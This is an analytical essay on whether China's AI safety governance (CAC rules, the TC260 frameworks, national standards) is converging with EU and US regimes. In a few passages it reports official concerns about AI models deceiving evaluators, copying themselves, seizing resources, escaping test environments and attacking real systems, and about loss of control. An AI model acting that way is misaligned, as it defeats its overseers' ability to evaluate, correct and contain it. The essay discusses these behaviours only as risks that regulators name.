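# Is China's AI safety governance converging with international frameworks?

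## What is being compared, and what would count as convergence

AI safety governance consists of the laws, technical standards and company promises that governments and developers use to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. China began building its system in 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms. It has since added rules on AI-generated content, technical standards and industry pledges. The European Union passed a single AI law, while the United States has no such law at the federal level and relies on voluntary arrangements. American and Chinese companies drive most of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems built on them), so it matters whether these regimes are growing more alike. For example, convergence could affect whether a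 regulator in Brussels can use the results of a safety test done in Shanghai.

Published descriptions differ on whether AI governance is converging. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), a comparative review, assumes "international convergence on responsible AI" but describes three different regimes: a risk-based law for all sectors in the EU, sector laws and voluntary guidance in the US, and a mandatory, state-centred system in China. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) call the regulatory frameworks of the same three "fundamentally divergent and mutually unintelligible". The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because the review is referring to shared principles and Guo and Zhang are writing about what regulators do with them.

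### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers mostly use "safety" for harm a system causes through error, misuse or its own behaviour, and "security" for defence against attackers or of the state. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that anquan can refer to the extreme risks of advanced AI, the cybersecurity of a model or the control of politically sensitive content, which is why some translators write "safety/security". The word also has a Communist Party sense. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese official terms, describes "comprehensive national security" as covering politics, the economy and culture, with the protection of Party rule as its primary goal.

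The translation of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", can decide whether China appears to be converging with international frameworks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require an *anquan* assessment of services that can sway public opinion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, translates this as "security assessment". If it were translated as "safety assessment", the requirement would look like a match for the model evaluations that EU law requires. But Sheehan, who uses "safety/security evaluations" for a similar requirement in CAC's earlier rules, explains that the regulator wanted those evaluations to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

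Translators also differ in whether they use "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presents a Chinese think tank's paper as an "AI Security White Paper". Five years later, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, used "safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, then switched to "security" in the document's opening principles. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short news item on the same document, has "safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence. A count of English titles would therefore show a rise in Chinese "AI safety" documents that is partly due to translators' choices. No single English word fits the newest text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes models that deceive their evaluators, illegal output, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips in one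 list of anquan risks.

Context often settles what anquan means. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for an oversight system for AI anquan. The clause came after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage on public emergencies, while a separate section dealt with the content that generative AI produces. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though he noted that an official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms and left out the extreme risks common in Western debate. He told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, that Party leaders had earlier used the term to mean mostly ideological and content security, but had lately begun to use "AI safety" in a way closer to Western usage.

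Alex Colville, a researcher at the same China Media Project, thinks this reading is too hopeful. He points to a 2025 national standard for generative AI services, whose list of 31 risks opens with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity. The two observations are compatible because Sheehan was reading a Party decision about public emergencies, while Colville was reading a technical standard for chatbots, and anquan has a different sense in each.

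Guo and Zhang collected official policy texts of 2023–2025 from the EU, the US and China and recorded which terms occur within fifteen words of one another. They then ranked the neighbours of "safety" and of anquan by a score that rises when two terms appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A score of zero means no association, and one means that the terms appear only together. In the EU texts the closest neighbour of "safety" is "health", at 0.52. In the US texts it is "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts "stability" comes first, at 0.24, then "evaluation/testing" and "rights/interests", both at 0.23, with "filing" a little lower.

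This fits the view that Chinese officials worry about social order, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's language suggests. "Stability" scores less than 0.02 higher than "testing". Part of the contrast arises from translation, because anquan means both "safety" and "security". The collection also mixes a statute, an American executive order that the next president revoked and a Chinese diplomatic initiative. Most importantly, the scores pool three years of texts, so they can show a difference but not whether it grew or shrank over that time.

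### The Chinese bodies

CAC is the lead regulator of public AI services. It issued the main binding rules and runs filing, the procedure for assessing and registering a public generative AI service before launch. For technical content it relies on TC260, which formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but works under CAC guidance. Under this arrangement, TC260 brought together research institutes, specialist agencies and companies to write Framework 3.0 and published it on 14 September 2026, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found that TC260 had acknowledged Alibaba and Huawei as contributors to version 2.0.

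The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) regulates products and markets, and issues national standards with the Standardization Administration. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial policy and telecoms, so it has an interest in both the AI sector's growth and its rules. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, in May 2026 CAC, MIIT and the state economic planner jointly issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that plan tasks and carry them out using tools, with little human intervention.

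Sheehan wrote in 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead AI governance. A new TC260 text is therefore good evidence of what CAC and its circle of experts think, but weaker evidence of what the industry ministry will enforce or what the Party leadership will prioritize.

### What legal force each text has

Chinese instruments fall into three layers, with sharp differences of force inside the middle one.

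| Layer | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | Binding on providers |
| Mandatory national standards (GB) | Standard on AI agent safety, in drafting in September 2026 | No one may sell or provide what fails the standard |
| Recommended national standards (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services | Voluntary in form, weightier in practice |
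| Frameworks | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | None |
| Voluntary commitments | AI Safety Commitments of 17 companies (December 2024) | None |

China has no general AI statute. *Bounding the Black Box* identifies three measures as the core of its binding AI rules: the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) and the 2023 measures on generative AI. China may pass a broader law, but *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter, found no rush to do so in the legislative plans it reviewed.

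Standards get their force from the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 2 divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which the state encourages them to adopt. Article 25 bars anyone from making, selling, importing or providing products and services that fall short of a mandatory standard, and violators face civil, administrative and in serious cases criminal liability. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, stress that even a mandatory standard is not itself law. It contains technical requirements, which a separate statute makes compulsory. The State Administration for Market Regulation's rules for making mandatory standards, *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), reflect this by requiring each one to have a named supervising department and an existing law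 or regulation under which that department can act against violations.

A text without legal force can gain force in more than one way. The clearest case is a set of requirements for chatbots and other generative AI services. TC260 released it as a draft for comment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and issued a finished technical document in early 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the document, counted more than 30 named risks, some recognised internationally, such as algorithmic bias, and others specific to Chinese censorship. In April 2025 the text became a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), effective 1 November that year. It is formally only "recommended", as the T in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates. But Colville notes that a company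 cannot legally launch a model in China until it has filed it with CAC and met the regulator's standards, so the filing requirement gives the standard force it lacks on its own.

Under the Standardization Law, a recommended standard also becomes binding on a company that declares it. Companies must announce which standards they follow, and Article 27 then requires their products and services to meet those standards.

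Full hardening means a mandatory national standard. The relevant ministry proposes and drafts the standard, though it may entrust the drafting to a committee such as TC260. The standardisation authority approves the project and assigns a number, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the text or delegates the approval. The permitted grounds for a mandatory standard include the safety of life and property, national security and ecological safety. The Chinese text uses the word anquan for all three, so a drafter need not choose between "safety" and "security". Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, reported in September 2026 that China had begun to draft a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents.

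Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn framework text into binding standards much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. The early record supports this. Four months after the first framework came out in September 2024, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, for labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks.

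Still, many framework passages may never become legal duties. The legal scholars 郗 and 柳 (2026) surveyed the technical standards that China's cybersecurity laws and regulations cite. They found few citations, mostly to a small number of mandatory standards, and some provisions that cite standards no one has written. A risk on TC260's list is a candidate for regulation, and treating it as a duty would overstate how much China has regulated.

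### The other side of the comparison

The EU has the firmest law, the AI Act, which legally requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act leaves much of the method open, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill it in. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which CSET explains as an assumption by regulators that the company is complying with the Act. The Code therefore has force because of the binding Act, much as GB/T 45654 does because of filing.

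The United States has a looser arrangement. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, Congress had passed no binding federal AI law as of early 2026. The best-known federal text, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary, although organisations in many countries use it as a reference. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, observes that state laws, especially California's, and companies' own safety policies fill the gap in federal law. "The American framework" can therefore mean NIST guidance, a state statute or a White House agreement with companies, and China may be closer to one of these than another.

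Company commitments form a third body of text, and they cross borders more easily than laws do. Many leading developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to thresholds and safeguards. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, international AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Sheehan records that the Beijing developer Zhipu AI became the first Chinese signatory. No regulator can fine a company solely for breaking such a promise, and a company can rewrite its own policy at any time.

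International AI governance consists of declarations, forums and voluntary technical standards, with no common rulebook. China, the United States, the EU and others signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but it placed no new requirements on any of them. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards that countries can adopt, and SAMR's rules direct drafters of China's mandatory standards to adopt international ones in light of national conditions. Chinese officials describe a general global framework as something still to be built. In version 3.0 of its principles, TC260 hopes for an early global governance framework with broad consensus and names the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for the work. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign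 ministry spokesperson called on all countries to build such a framework, with the United Nations in the main role.

National practice is uneven as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by people at Renmin University in Beijing and at Cambridge, used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study measures how prepared countries are, not how similar their practices are, but it implies that in several areas other countries have little settled practice for China to converge with or diverge from.

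The rules and policies with which China is compared are also changing. In January 2025 the US government revoked a 2023 executive order that had imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent developers. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, revised its safety policy to remove a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems the same year, and in September the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. In China, TC260 has published three versions of its framework in three years. Comparing China in 2026 with the original EU Act or Anthropic's 2025 policy would therefore give an outdated result.

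### Four levels at which to measure

Convergence means that the content of rules becomes more similar over time. Two countries that have both required labels on synthetic video from the start are similar, but they have not converged. Two regulators that add AI agents to their risk lists in the same year have not converged either if their lists differ as much afterwards as they did before. Showing convergence requires comparing the rules on at least two dates and identifying which side changed. If the EU delays a duty that China never had, their rules become more alike even though China has changed nothing, and it would be odd to attribute that to China accepting international norms.

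Movement can take place at four levels, and each calls for its own evidence.

The risks named in official texts are the easiest to compare and the easiest to change. A committee can add "loss of control", where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, without obliging anyone to do anything about it. Legal duties are harder to change and more informative. Comparing them means asking whom a rule binds, what they must test or report, and what happens if they refuse. Company practice can go beyond the law or fall short of it. A developer may run a dangerous-capability evaluation (a test of whether a model could materially help cause severe harm) that no regulator asked for, or file the required papers and do little else. Institutional links are the memberships, agreements and working channels through which one country's officials and testers deal with another's. These links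 can grow while rules stay far apart, as happened with the Bletchley signatures.

China and the EU show how two systems can agree at one level, the risks they name, and differ at the next, the legal duties they impose. TC260's version 2.0 discusses both loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the EU Code of Practice lists both among the risks that signatories must always assess. There is movement as well, since Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 treated catastrophic risks in more depth than the 2024 version. The EU Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce such risks whether or not they sign the Code. In China, Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025, control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of binding AI rules. The national standards that came out that year dealt with current harms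 rather than frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. The mandatory standard on AI agents could narrow the gap in legal duties if its final text requires developers to test for loss of control and CAC or another department enforces it.

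## Three answers: convergence, divergence, or a separate system

Analysts give three answers on whether China's AI safety governance is moving towards that of other countries. Some think Chinese scientists and officials increasingly share the worries of their Western counterparts and are building similar safeguards. Others think the shared vocabulary hides a system whose main purpose is political control. A third group thinks Beijing acknowledges many of the risks but wants the rules to come from the United Nations and from bodies it helps to lead. Few analysts hold any of these views in a pure form, and several concede much of a rival's case.

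### The case for convergence

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, base their case on how ideas reach Chinese officials. First, leading Chinese scientists came to fear catastrophic risks, a change Sheehan dates to around 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself beyond human control. It warned that the outcome would be catastrophic without countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a similar warning.

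Sheehan next argues that Chinese officials listen to these scientists. He says academics fill the government's advisory bodies and often have more say over policy than academics in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. He gives the example of an expert committee of the science ministry, which in 2021 called for AI to remain "always under human control". Two years later, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words.

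In the last step, official guidance turns into rules. Sheehan and Singer think TC260's framework shows what regulators may actually do because its main readers are Chinese. The committee released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, which would have been the obvious place to release a diplomatic document. If all three steps hold, Chinese rules should gradually cover the risks that Western developers worry about. Sheehan and Singer do not expect controls on political content to lose their central place.

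Singer made a related argument in a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest. The paper described the founding of the China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA), a Chinese counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, as evidence that safety ideas can spread "across different political systems" while taking national forms. These ideas can also lose content as they spread. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* collected more than 60 mainland media items about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were credible and conveyed urgency, but they often avoided US-China competition and Party control.

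Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion from a study of about 20 Chinese and Western language models by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory looked for much the same dangers as Western researchers and got similar results, so Clark wrote in *Import AI 422* in July that "China cares about the same safety risks as us" (Clark, 2025). That is a broad claim to base on one state-affiliated laboratory, whose work can show which risks Chinese researchers measure but not which ones companies must fix.

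Clark did not treat shared concern as a reason to trust China. A month earlier, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he told a congressional committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and had to get safety right. He also testified that DeepSeek's R1 model rarely refused to answer questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's tests, according to a follow-up question published by the U.S. Congress (2025). Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the finding fits a distinction that his newsletter headline does not make clear, between caring about a risk and building a safeguard against it.

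Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, argues most directly for convergence. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". His reasons, according to the host's summary of his interview on The Cognitive Revolution (*Chinese AI*), are that China tests consumer AI products before launch, has raised AI safety to a top national security concern, and has a growing number of researchers working on the same problems as researchers in the West. According to the summary, China's national standards also cover loss of control. That was truer of the TC260 framework than of the standards issued in 2025, which dealt mostly with present harms.

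Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, made the most recent version of the case in a November 2026 *Financial Times* column. She was responding to a claim she often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She thinks people use this claim to block new safeguards in the United States. She had made a similar complaint in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, calling it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

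She concedes that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, and that the main purpose of government review before launch is to check that models follow the content rules. But the Party also needs to respond to public complaints to keep power, so domestic incidents often lead to new rules. When Baidu launched a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have since ruled in favor of people who lost their jobs to AI.

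Sacks then gives examples that have little to do with censorship. In September 2026, a body linked to CAC published a report on frontier AI risks, from attacks on energy and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and called for tests before deployment. She thinks a reader could mistake the report for an American or European memo. Some Chinese rules are also stricter than Western ones. A new regulation on companion chatbots, which deals with self-harm and suicide among users, led some worried companies to remove their AI agents from app stores. In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property.

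These examples are good evidence that China cares about AI safety, but weaker evidence of convergence. A Chinese chatbot rule that goes further than Western law makes the two systems less alike, even if safety advocates in both places would welcome it.

### The case for divergence

In a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville argues that Sheehan, Singer and Clark see too much common ground. His evidence is the filing system, because the standards a model must meet before launch show what the state means by anquan in practice. The 2025 standard's list of risks opens with "core socialist values". The standard also requires each developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

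A set of sample questions for such a test is sold as a supplement to the standard and was partly written by a body that helped draft the standard. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". It can also class academic research or public art as terrorism and extremism.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments, which Singer had cited as a sign of consensus with Western developers. Colville uses the standard to interpret these commitments. Ten of the signatories contributed to the standard, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. Colville concludes that when these companies promise "AI safety and security", they probably mean a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

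Colville also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock answers about the government's efforts for all ethnic groups and named no programme. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but added praise for the government's work. When he asked Zhipu's model about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that no such process existed.

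The standard is strong evidence that political control comes first among the requirements a Chinese developer must meet before launch. The chatbot answers illustrate the result, but the test was very small, with three models and a couple of questions. Colville's reading of the commitments is less secure, because a company can help write a censorship standard and still run separate tests for dangerous capabilities. He allows for this when he notes that companies have their own internal safety benchmarks and that some of the 31 listed risks match international ones.

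He also makes an argument that the others mostly leave aside. Some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. From that point of view, the Chinese system creates one of the dangers that safety work should prevent, and closer alignment with it would be a loss.

In *China is scared of AI*, a *New York Times* essay, Kyle Chan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what Chinese leaders fear. He argues that China has "a different set of worries". American companies expect AI systems to soon speed up the development of better ones, perhaps beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on this too, but they have less computing power and think that point is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that contradict the official line on Tiananmen Square,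 emotional dependence on AI, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Chan therefore sees little reason for Beijing to accept a slowdown, although he finds limited signs of growing concern about cyberattacks and runaway systems.

Chan and Tse both think the two countries rank the risks differently, so their views are closer than they seem. Tse treats this difference as a detail within a broad agreement, while Chan thinks cooperation will be impossible until Americans understand it.

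In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". If she is right, outsiders can infer little from the absence of public dissent about whether Chinese researchers and citizens agree with official policy. Sacks's example of the taxi drivers suggests that some public pressure still gets through, at least when it concerns jobs.

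### The case for a separate system

The third view takes Chinese officials' statements about risk more or less at face value and focuses on who should write the rules. In July 2026 Xi told an audience in Shanghai that countries had to keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on extreme AI risk. MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging, so the collection is weak evidence of how much they influence Chinese policy. It does include earlier calls for a UN role. China's 2023 initiative supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang repeated the call for rules under a UN framework at Davos in 2025.

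Beijing clarified its own argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow frontier development. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day he accepted that governments needed to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI "getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he argued that because AI is developing very fast and no country or company can find effective solutions alone, all countries should build the rules together, with the UN as the "main channel".

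The two statements are consistent if Beijing objected to the source and terms of the proposal. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, Lim Min Zhang (2026) writes that Amodei's essay presents AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A government cast as authoritarian would have little reason to accept a plan based on that description. Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal seat where AI standards are set. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

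Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly expressed concern about being excluded from international governance, and he thought this could partly explain why China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Xi made the same point more warmly in his Shanghai speech, where he asked for "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo by one country, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

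China's talks with the United States make the question harder to answer. In late September the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither agreed to slow anything down. A reporter then asked the foreign ministry whether the two-country arrangement meant China had changed its position on global governance. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China would also keep talking to the United States.

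A sceptic could reply that demanding a worldwide consensus suits Beijing, because reaching one would take years and no outside rule would bind Chinese developers in the meantime. The foreign ministry's statements are not enough to establish whether Beijing wants strict global rules or prefers a forum that is unlikely to produce them soon.

### What each view predicts

In 2024, Sheehan named some signs to watch for: China giving more power to institutions that work on frontier safety, building their evaluations into regulation, or creating an equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. The other writers do not set out tests this clearly, but their arguments lead to different expectations.

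| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Risks such as loss of control move from frameworks into binding standards, and safety testers influence which models may launch | These risks stay in non-binding texts for years while content rules keep getting stricter |
| Divergence | Regulators continue to concentrate on political content and social stability, and treat weapons or loss of control as side issues | CAC holds back a model that passes the political tests because it fails a dangerous-capability evaluation |
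| Separate system | China adopts many similar safeguards at home but rejects schemes designed without it, and favours the UN and bodies it helps to lead | China accepts outside inspection or binding limits that it had no part in writing |

The founding of CnAISDA meets part of Sheehan's third sign, though a new institution counts for more if it can influence what companies release. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while CAC finished its rules on generative AI. This episode fits more than one view. It shows that the regulator can hold back a whole industry, which matters for convergence, but the rules mainly concerned content.

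The first and third views can both be correct. China could adopt safeguards much like those in Europe while refusing to join the bodies where Europeans discuss them. The harder disagreements concern how the Chinese system works.

### Political control alongside catastrophic risk

Colville thinks the Party's political goals place "serious constraints" on Chinese companies and scientists who want to work on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer think concerns about political control and catastrophic risk can reinforce each other, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

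Recent statements by Chinese security officials support the idea that concerns about political content and dangerous AI capabilities can coexist. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned both that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Earlier that month Wang Lihong, a senior official at CAC, the regulator that checks chatbots for political content, called for vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

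Model behavior suggests that political safeguards have come first. DeepSeek's R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's tests, while a later version of R1 gave Colville a stock answer about Uyghur culture. DeepSeek may have done little more than the law required, so this does not show that censorship work diverted effort from preventing misuse.

Economic growth may compete with safety more than censorship does. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on how China sees its economy and technological position. Sheehan quotes a saying common among Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If China worries about falling behind the United States, it could therefore weaken rules on dangerous capabilities while keeping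 political controls in place.

### What documents can predict

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from texts, so it matters how much texts reveal. The most systematic comparison is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, government policies, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. Most dated from 2023 or later. The researchers read them in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed.

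They then graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability; too little transparency for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
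| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; lack of explainability | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed more about risks than about what to do, and they could differ greatly even where the grade was "moderate". Both wanted models evaluated before and after release, but the American documents emphasised whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The closest Chinese test, by a state-linked research academy, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security" beside gambling and pornography. It checked whether a model produced forbidden text, whereas the US government's 2023 order on AI was about how much a model would add to what a person could already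 find on the internet. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its chatbot requirements but removed the reference in a later draft.

Tse could cite the study's column on risks and Colville its details of the evaluations, and both would be reporting it correctly. The study cannot show which of them is right because it covers only one period. The researchers note "increasing convergence" in the content of evaluations, but they did not measure it by comparing earlier documents with later ones.

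The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from the 2023 order, which has since been revoked. The sample includes only three American companies, compared with 13 Chinese corporate documents. Two of the researchers graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how consistently its members had marked the passages. It also left out state and provincial rules, including California's. One of the two sources for government documents was a report by Concordia AI, Tse's organisation, although nothing suggests that this biased the results.

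Most importantly, Siddiqui and colleagues compared what governments and companies wrote, not what regulators enforced. Sheehan and Singer would answer that Chinese guidance has become standards before. Colville would ask which parts of the guidance become standards, since political content has driven the binding rules so far. A framework is therefore a poor predictor of what officials will check first.

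Companies may also face pressure from outside the texts. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a December Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

### Shared practice without shared institutions

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that China can build its own institutions without developing tests and safeguards that nobody else can use. It proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible for now and that the most important decisions will be domestic. This puts him closer to the separate-system view than his place among the convergence writers suggests.

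The two countries could still exchange methods. American researchers have more experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system of registration and model testing. Sheehan accepts that some technical knowledge is risky to share, since learning how to test for a capability can help someone build it. As a rule of thumb, he favours sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. One that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

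Talks would also let each side judge how well the other understands a risk. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese official who claims to be testing for it, but detailed questions can reveal whether anyone has thought seriously about how to run such tests. Sheehan argues that without that knowledge, leaders in both countries will assume the worst and race faster.

Safety in parallel answers part of an argument that Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing often: the United States must slow down, but it cannot unless China does, and China will not. The approach avoids this deadlock for measures that a country would want anyway, such as better tests. It does not help with a slowdown, which would put the country that goes first at a disadvantage, and Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough.

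Schaefer is less hopeful about cooperation under pressure. She thinks a major security incident could change how China manages the release of open-weight models, but its conduct during Covid-19 suggests to her that it would close itself off and not share what had happened. Colville's evidence suggests a separate problem, which is that two countries can both require "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and still learn little from each other if one tests whether models help with weapons and the other tests what they say about Taiwan.

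## Whether the frameworks name the same risks

Chinese, European and international risk lists now overlap heavily on the gravest dangers. All of them include help with making weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Much of the recent change has been on the Chinese side, where TC260 has rewritten its list twice since 2024. The lists differ more in the other risks they include and in how they separate serious risks from minor ones.

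### Three versions of the TC260 Framework

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), in the English copy from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, states two purposes: to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, and to build consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. Version 1.0 sorted risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself (for example, biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can explain), and application risks, which come from how people use it.

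Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already listed loss of control as a risk, but a distant one. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). It added a third class, derivative risks, which are AI's wider effects on society. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives employment and ethics as examples in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 calls for keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology out of a model's training material to guard against the misuse of AI for weapons.

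TC260's second version also grades risks, while version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A risk's grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

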